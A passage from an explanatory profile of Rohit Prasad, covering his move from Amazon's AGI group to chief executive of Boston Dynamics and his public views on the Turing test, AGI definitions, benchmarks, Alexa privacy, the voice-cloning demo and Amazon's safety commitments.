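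Near the end of the memo, Jassy wrote that Prasad "has decided to leave Amazon at the end of this year". He praised Prasad's leadership and technical vision but did not explain the decision. Prasad had given GeekWire no hint of it at re:Invent two weeks earlier.

Goldman called the news "somewhat of a surprise", then recalled two years of reports that Amazon's work on Alexa and AGI had fallen behind its competitors. She also mentioned layoffs the week before and an analyst's remark that Amazon was in "last place" among cloud companies in AI. Neither Goldman nor GeekWire reported any evidence that Amazon had pushed Prasad out, though readers could easily infer it from this background. The reorganisation is another possible reason for his departure. Prasad had reported directly to Jassy as head of the AGI group, but the group would now report to Jassy through DeSantis. Prasad may have disliked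 the new arrangement, or Amazon may have designed it knowing that he was leaving. The public evidence does not show why he left.

### Boston Dynamics

Boston Dynamics spun off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992 and became famous for videos of robots that run, dance and do backflips. Google, SoftBank and Hyundai have owned it in turn. It sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories, and Stretch, which unloads boxes from trailers. Its most ambitious project is Atlas, a humanoid robot that can lift 110 pounds (50 kg).

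Robert Playter, who had joined Boston Dynamics in 1994 and become chief executive in 2019, left on 27 February 2026. The company said he planned to retire (Wessling, 2026, *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*). Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, ran the company for the next seven months. She said she had reorganised the whole company about two weeks into the job (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*).

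Several other senior people left around this time, including Scott Kuindersma, the head of robotics research. *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a report on the departures by the news site Semafor. Former employees told Semafor that the board was unhappy about the company's shrinking lead and wanted usable humanoids delivered to Hyundai sooner.

Prasad took over on 7 October. The company said it had appointed him to speed up its work on Physical AI, its term for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, and to sell more of the results. Jaehoon Chang, vice chair of Hyundai Motor Group and chair of the Boston Dynamics board, cited Prasad's "proven ability to turn AI into products at global scale", as INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026) reports. Prasad also expected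 to join the board, subject to approval. He had been based in the Boston area for more than 25 years.

Pearl (2026) notes in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that Prasad's background is mainly in AI, not robotics, although Alexa gave him experience with AI inside a physical product. Huxiu explains why Hyundai might want someone with that background. If engineers have to reprogram and test a robot whenever a part, a shelf or a factory changes, every sale becomes a custom project. A robot that learns new tasks from a small amount of data would be much cheaper to install, and Boston Dynamics says it can quickly copy a skill from one Atlas to all the others. But mistakes are more serious than they were at Amazon, because a heavy robot that fails on a production line can stop the line or injure someone, while a wrong answer from Alexa is usually an annoyance.

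In January 2026 Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to put DeepMind's foundation models into Atlas, so some of Atlas's AI will come from another company, as with Alexa+.

Prasad inherits Hyundai's plan to have a factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). Pearl cites a May 2026 Semafor report that Boston Dynamics was building four Atlas robots a month, or 48 a year.

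Demand inside Hyundai should be less of a problem. Pearl reports a plan to use 25,000 robots in Hyundai and Kia factories, while McMaster told Estrada that the group had committed to about 50,000. The figures may cover different periods or different kinds of robot.

Price is another obstacle. Experts cited by Pearl estimate that an Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that this could fall to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000 of them. Actuators, the components that move the joints, account for about 70% of the cost of parts. McMaster said Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, would produce them at cost.

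The company lost 528.4 billion won (more than $300 million) in 2025 and a total of nearly 1.7 trillion won from 2021 to 2025, according to Huxiu, which cited figures that Reuters took from the Hyundai company Glovis. In September 2026 a Hyundai executive said that a stock-market listing in 2027 was unlikely.

Competitors have also reached factories first. In a ten-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot made by the American company Figure moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. Hyundai's orders can keep Boston Dynamics busy, but they won't show whether customers outside the group would pay for Atlas.

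Boston Dynamics has made several announcements since Prasad arrived, though much of the work was probably under way before then. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reported on 1 October that Atlas was already training at Hyundai's plant in Georgia, learning to sort car parts into the order workers need them.

In early November the company unveiled the second-generation Stretch. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026) reports that it can unload up to 1,000 cases an hour and run for two shifts on one battery. Engineers removed 81% of the internal wiring, or about 800 metres. A few days later the company released a video of an Atlas robot, with wheels for feet, jumping and spinning 360 degrees. This robot is a research platform and not for sale, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree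 spinning jump on wheels* (2026). On 17 November The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that Atlas was going to a semiconductor factory for the first time, to be tested under real working conditions.

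## What has he said in public about AGI and safety?

Prasad's best-known argument about machine intelligence is that the Turing test is obsolete. He made it in an essay for Fast Company at the end of December 2020, when he was head scientist of Alexa. The discussion site Slashdot carried a long extract under the title *VP and Head Scientist of Alexa at Amazon*. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

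### The case against the Turing test

Prasad complained that the Turing test penalises a machine for its strengths. A computer can give the cube root of 3,434,756 (about 150.9) at once, but it would have to pause first to pass for a person. Turing had foreseen this, and the machine he imagined in his 1950 paper waits about 30 seconds before adding two five-digit numbers, then gets the sum wrong.

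The test also covers only text, while AI systems were increasingly able to hear and see through sensors. It doesn't measure usefulness either. Someone who asks an assistant to turn off the garage lights wants the lights off and a short "OK", not a conversation. Prasad's other objection was about deception. He wrote that people would still like to know that an assistant is an AI, even when it reads a story to a child. He thought machines posing as people were a real risk, and gave the spread of deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people) as an early sign.

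He proposed that developers instead aim to combine human-like abilities, such as common sense and command of language, with a machine's speed, memory and capacity to carry out tasks. Such a system would learn many tasks and adapt to new situations "far beyond what a regular person can do".

Slashdot's readers soon found the main weakness in Prasad's argument. One wrote that useful machines that can't pass the Turing test don't make it obsolete. Another pointed out that Turing's paper begins with the question of whether machines can think, which is different from the question of what companies ought to build. Prasad's examples show that an intelligent machine might fail the test, but not that an unintelligent one could pass. Turing had already granted that an intelligent machine might fail, and replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass.

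A reader who brought up ELIZA had a better argument against the test. This program from the 1960s mostly turned users' statements into questions, yet some people felt that it understood them. If judges are that easy to fool, we learn little about a machine when it passes.

Prasad's alternative has no pass mark, because he did not say how many tasks a system must learn or how new a situation must be. Choosing tasks is also harder than it looks. Data Science Central's *Not Everything Needs to be “AI”*, a reply to his essay, gives the example of chess. People thought that playing chess clearly required intelligence until computers reached grandmaster level largely by searching through possible moves. But a test of usefulness can have a definite result. Fortune (2023) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, also considered the Turing test outmoded. He suggested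 giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million.

Prasad's general complaint about the Turing test has become common. In August 2026, a policy article in *Science* argued that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussion of AGI, although researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge.

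A year before the essay, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Prasad called dialogue between people and machines "one of the best tests of intelligence". He thought it harder than chess or Go because a conversation has no fixed goal. Someone planning a weekend, for example, may change the destination halfway through. The remark is compatible with the essay because he was praising conversation rather than imitation, and he had already used the example of the lights. The judges in the Alexa Prize finals likewise decided whether a conversation had stalled, not whether the speaker was human.

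He also told Fridman that AI was "quite far" from AGI. MIT Technology Review's *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today’s AI* (2019) covered a conference talk he had given that March on the limits of all AI assistants.

### What "generalizable intelligence" meant

At the end of 2021 Prasad published an essay on Amazon's research site, *“Ambient intelligence” will accelerate advances in general AI*. By ambient intelligence he meant AI built into the surroundings, which responds to requests, anticipates needs and otherwise stays in the background. He thought it offered a practical route to general intelligence, which he defined as the ability to:

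- learn several tasks jointly instead of modelling each one separately
- keep adapting within known tasks without explicit human supervision
- learn new tasks directly from the people who use the system

He repeated the idea in June 2022 at re:MARS, Amazon's conference on machine learning, automation, robotics and space, now calling it "generalizable intelligence". In the accompanying interview, Amazon Science's *Alexa's head scientist on conversational exploration, ambient AI* (2022), he said the term did not imply an "all-knowing, all-capable, über AI". A system only had to accomplish multiple tasks, adapt quickly to changing surroundings and learn new concepts with little human input. But VentureBeat's report on the speech described the goal as AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can, which is much closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

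Prasad believed that some of this already existed. Amazon had trained the Alexa Teacher Model on customers' requests and used it for several tasks, including speech recognition and predicting the course of a dialogue. If a customer taught Alexa a word for a lighting setting, Alexa could learn to apply it to a speaker too.

Researchers could turn the speaker example into a proper test by teaching a system 100 words in one setting and counting how many it used correctly in another. Prasad gave no such score, and "multiple tasks" could mean three or 3,000. His definition describes a direction Alexa was already moving in, so it is hard to see how Alexa could have failed to meet it.

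### Recordings and a grandmother's voice

An assistant that anticipates needs must have a lot of information about the household. In April 2019, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to and transcribe Alexa recordings to improve the software. Many customers had not expected this, as Newcomb (2019) explained in *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I.*

In his 2021 essay, Prasad called customer privacy "an uncompromisable tenet" and an area for invention. His main example was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Developers usually achieve it by adding a calculated amount of random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. The noise tends to make the model less accurate, and Alexa researchers had won a best-paper award for reducing that loss. Another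 of their methods automatically rephrased training text while keeping its meaning.

These methods limit what a finished model can reveal, but they don't control who may hear a recording before training. Prasad did not discuss the human reviewers in the essay. He wanted Alexa to depend less on data labelled by people, which might reduce the need for reviewers to listen to recordings. But he also wanted it to make sense of the "people, and activity around you", partly through cameras, which would require collecting more kinds of personal information.

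Prasad's 2022 re:MARS speech caused a sharper dispute. He showed a video in which a child asks, "Alexa, can Grandma finish reading me *The Wizard of Oz*?" Alexa agrees in its usual voice, then reads in the voice of the child's dead grandmother. Amazon's software needed less than a minute of the grandmother's recorded speech, according to the NPR report *Amazon's Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative's voice* (Michigan Public, 2022).

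Prasad said the team had treated the problem as voice conversion rather than speech generation. Voice conversion software takes speech that already has its words, timing and intonation, and makes it sound like another speaker. It therefore has to learn what is distinctive about the grandmother's voice, but not how to read a story aloud from scratch.

He gave two reasons for showing the feature. The first was that many people had lost someone during the COVID-19 pandemic, and although AI could not remove the pain, it could "make their memories last". The second was that a surprising number of people treated Alexa as a companion, and he said "empathy and affect are key for building trust" in that role.

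Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, asked whether it was right to copy the voice of a dead person who had never agreed to it. Someone who made a recording for their family did not necessarily agree to have new speech generated from it. He also thought the feature might comfort grieving people, as old videos do, and that the demonstration was a useful reminder not to trust what one hears.

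Others worried that such a tool could be used to impersonate living people. A Twitter user quoted in *Amazon's plan for Alexa to mimic anyone's voice raises fears* (Mellor, 2022) asked how soon criminals would use it to phone people's relatives and beg for money. Microsoft had already restricted its own voice-copying technology because of the risk of impersonation. An Amazon spokesperson told Mellor that the demonstration was based on exploratory research, and the company gave no release date.

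The demonstration is also somewhat at odds with Prasad's essay of 18 months earlier, in which he warned about deepfakes and gave a child's story as an example of when people would want to know that the reader was an AI. Nobody is deceived in the video, because the child asks Alexa for the voice and Alexa first answers in its own. But a scammer with the same software could leave out that introduction, and Prasad did not address that problem in his remarks about memory and trust.

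### From a pragmatic goal to AGI

By September 2023 Prasad was running the AGI group and defining AGI much more broadly than before. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*, that AGI means AI is "capable of any tasks that you want it to do". Fifteen months earlier he had said that generalizable intelligence did not mean an AI that could accomplish any task. Both definitions called for learning with little human input, but the range of tasks had grown from several to all. Prasad presented the two as one continuous aim, saying that Amazon's "arc has always been generalized intelligence".

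He described large language models as a "waypoint" towards that goal. He said they had limited memory, could not really calculate without a tool and could reason only over short stretches, but he expected developers to overcome these limits.

He also spoke of "aligning" models. In AI safety the word usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it becomes very capable. Prasad's examples were more immediate. If a customer at home says "it's hot in here", the model should offer to turn down the thermostat, not suggest going to the beach, and it should not invent answers. These are real alignment problems, but solving them would not show how to control a system that could do any task.

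Asked what came next, he called himself an optimist. He predicted new kinds of jobs and greater economic benefits, and said there would be "a much better planet if AGI does its things right". The "if" implies that AGI could go wrong, but he did not describe how.

In 2024 *Time* reported that AGI was Prasad's "north star". He wrote to the magazine that the number of years it took was not important, and that the goal was to pursue "the most advanced, trusted and sustainable AI" that anyone could use with minimal effort. This described a direction without specifying what would count as reaching AGI, so it was even less of a test than his earlier definitions.

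That December an interviewer asked him whether language models were still improving as fast as before. "Every time we come close to a wall, there's a new dimension," he replied, according to Del Rey. He argued that developers had repeatedly found new ways around technical barriers. The models did keep improving rapidly over the next two years, although developers' past success did not guarantee this.

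He came closest to naming a pass-or-fail test at the 2025 IA Summit, a conference held by the venture capital firm Madrona. He was discussing Nova Act, an Amazon model that operates software through its on-screen buttons and menus. Madrona's *Inside Amazon’s Model Factory* reports that he described a milestone towards AGI, an AI that can do everything people do with a computer as well as an expert can. Researchers could test this by giving experts and the AI the same computer tasks and having other experts judge the results without knowing who did what. This is a much clearer standard than a north star, though researchers would still have to choose the tasks, and a single failure would rule out "everything".

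### "None of these benchmarks are real"

A few weeks before he left Amazon, Prasad dismissed the tests that most of the industry uses. "I want real-world utility. None of these benchmarks are real," he told Heath (2025) in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*. He said proper benchmarking would require every developer to use the same training data and would keep the test questions completely hidden.

The second condition is reasonable, because a model that has seen the questions in training may recall the answers instead of working them out. Prasad was familiar with this kind of testing, since NIST had tested BBN's systems on data the teams had not seen. The first condition helps a scientist compare training methods, but a customer choosing between two finished models only needs to know which works better.

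Heath noted that the argument was convenient for Amazon. The previous version of Nova ranked 79th on LMArena, where people choose between pairs of answers from unnamed models. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain that rank because users write their own questions, though LMArena has other flaws, such as rewarding a pleasing style.

Prasad's point about usefulness had more support. He told SiliconANGLE, in *Nova Forge aims to close AI’s domain knowledge gap* (2025), that a new model's benchmark scores can look great until "the production reality sets in". The online forum company Reddit was using Nova Forge to train a model on 23 years of moderation decisions. Its technology chief, Chris Slowe, told Heath, in the longer version *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter*, that what counted was the model's expertise in Reddit. One of the model's tasks was to apply the rule "Don't be a jerk".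 No general benchmark measures how well a model does that, but Reddit could test it by comparing the model's decisions with those of experienced moderators. Prasad offered no common way to measure usefulness, though it needs measuring too.

Prasad valued usefulness over test performance in both the 2020 essay and this interview. That view suited Amazon both times, since Alexa would have failed a Turing test and Nova ranked low, though that does not make it insincere.

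### His words and Amazon's promises

Prasad's statements on responsible AI are mostly general. In 2021 he wrote that Alexa should have the qualities people value in a trustworthy person, such as "discretion, fairness, and ethical behavior". He cited some research as evidence, including a set of more than 23,000 sentence openings that developers can use to check whether a language model completes them in a biased way.

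Amazon's formal commitments are more specific. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside testers, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The promises applied to models more powerful than those already available. They exempted the default voices of AI assistants, which would cover Alexa's usual voice but probably not an imitation of a real person's voice, such as that of someone's grandmother.

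Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, sets thresholds for three dangerous abilities. A model would cross them if it could:

- guide a non-expert in making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- give a moderately skilled attacker substantial help in finding and exploiting serious new software flaws
- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models

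Amazon committed to testing its most capable models for these abilities and to not releasing any model that crossed a threshold unless it had suitable safeguards. An AI that reached Prasad's milestone, doing everything an expert can do on a computer, would probably cross the third threshold, because people do most AI research on computers. Madrona's account of his talk does not make this connection.

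Prasad is not known to have helped draft either document. Adam Selipsky, then head of Amazon's cloud division, represented the company at the White House. The framework applied to models from Prasad's group, but that alone does not show whether he shaped it.

An Aspen Ideas biography from his time as Amazon's head scientist for AGI lists Prasad as a board director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations to work on making AI beneficial. The biography includes no dates for his term or details of his work on the board.

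A search found no public statement by Prasad on extinction risk, regulation or a pause in AI development, and none on robot safety since he joined Boston Dynamics. His statement on his appointment, as quoted by INDIA New England News, is about building systems that "create meaningful value in real-world environments" and does not mention safety.
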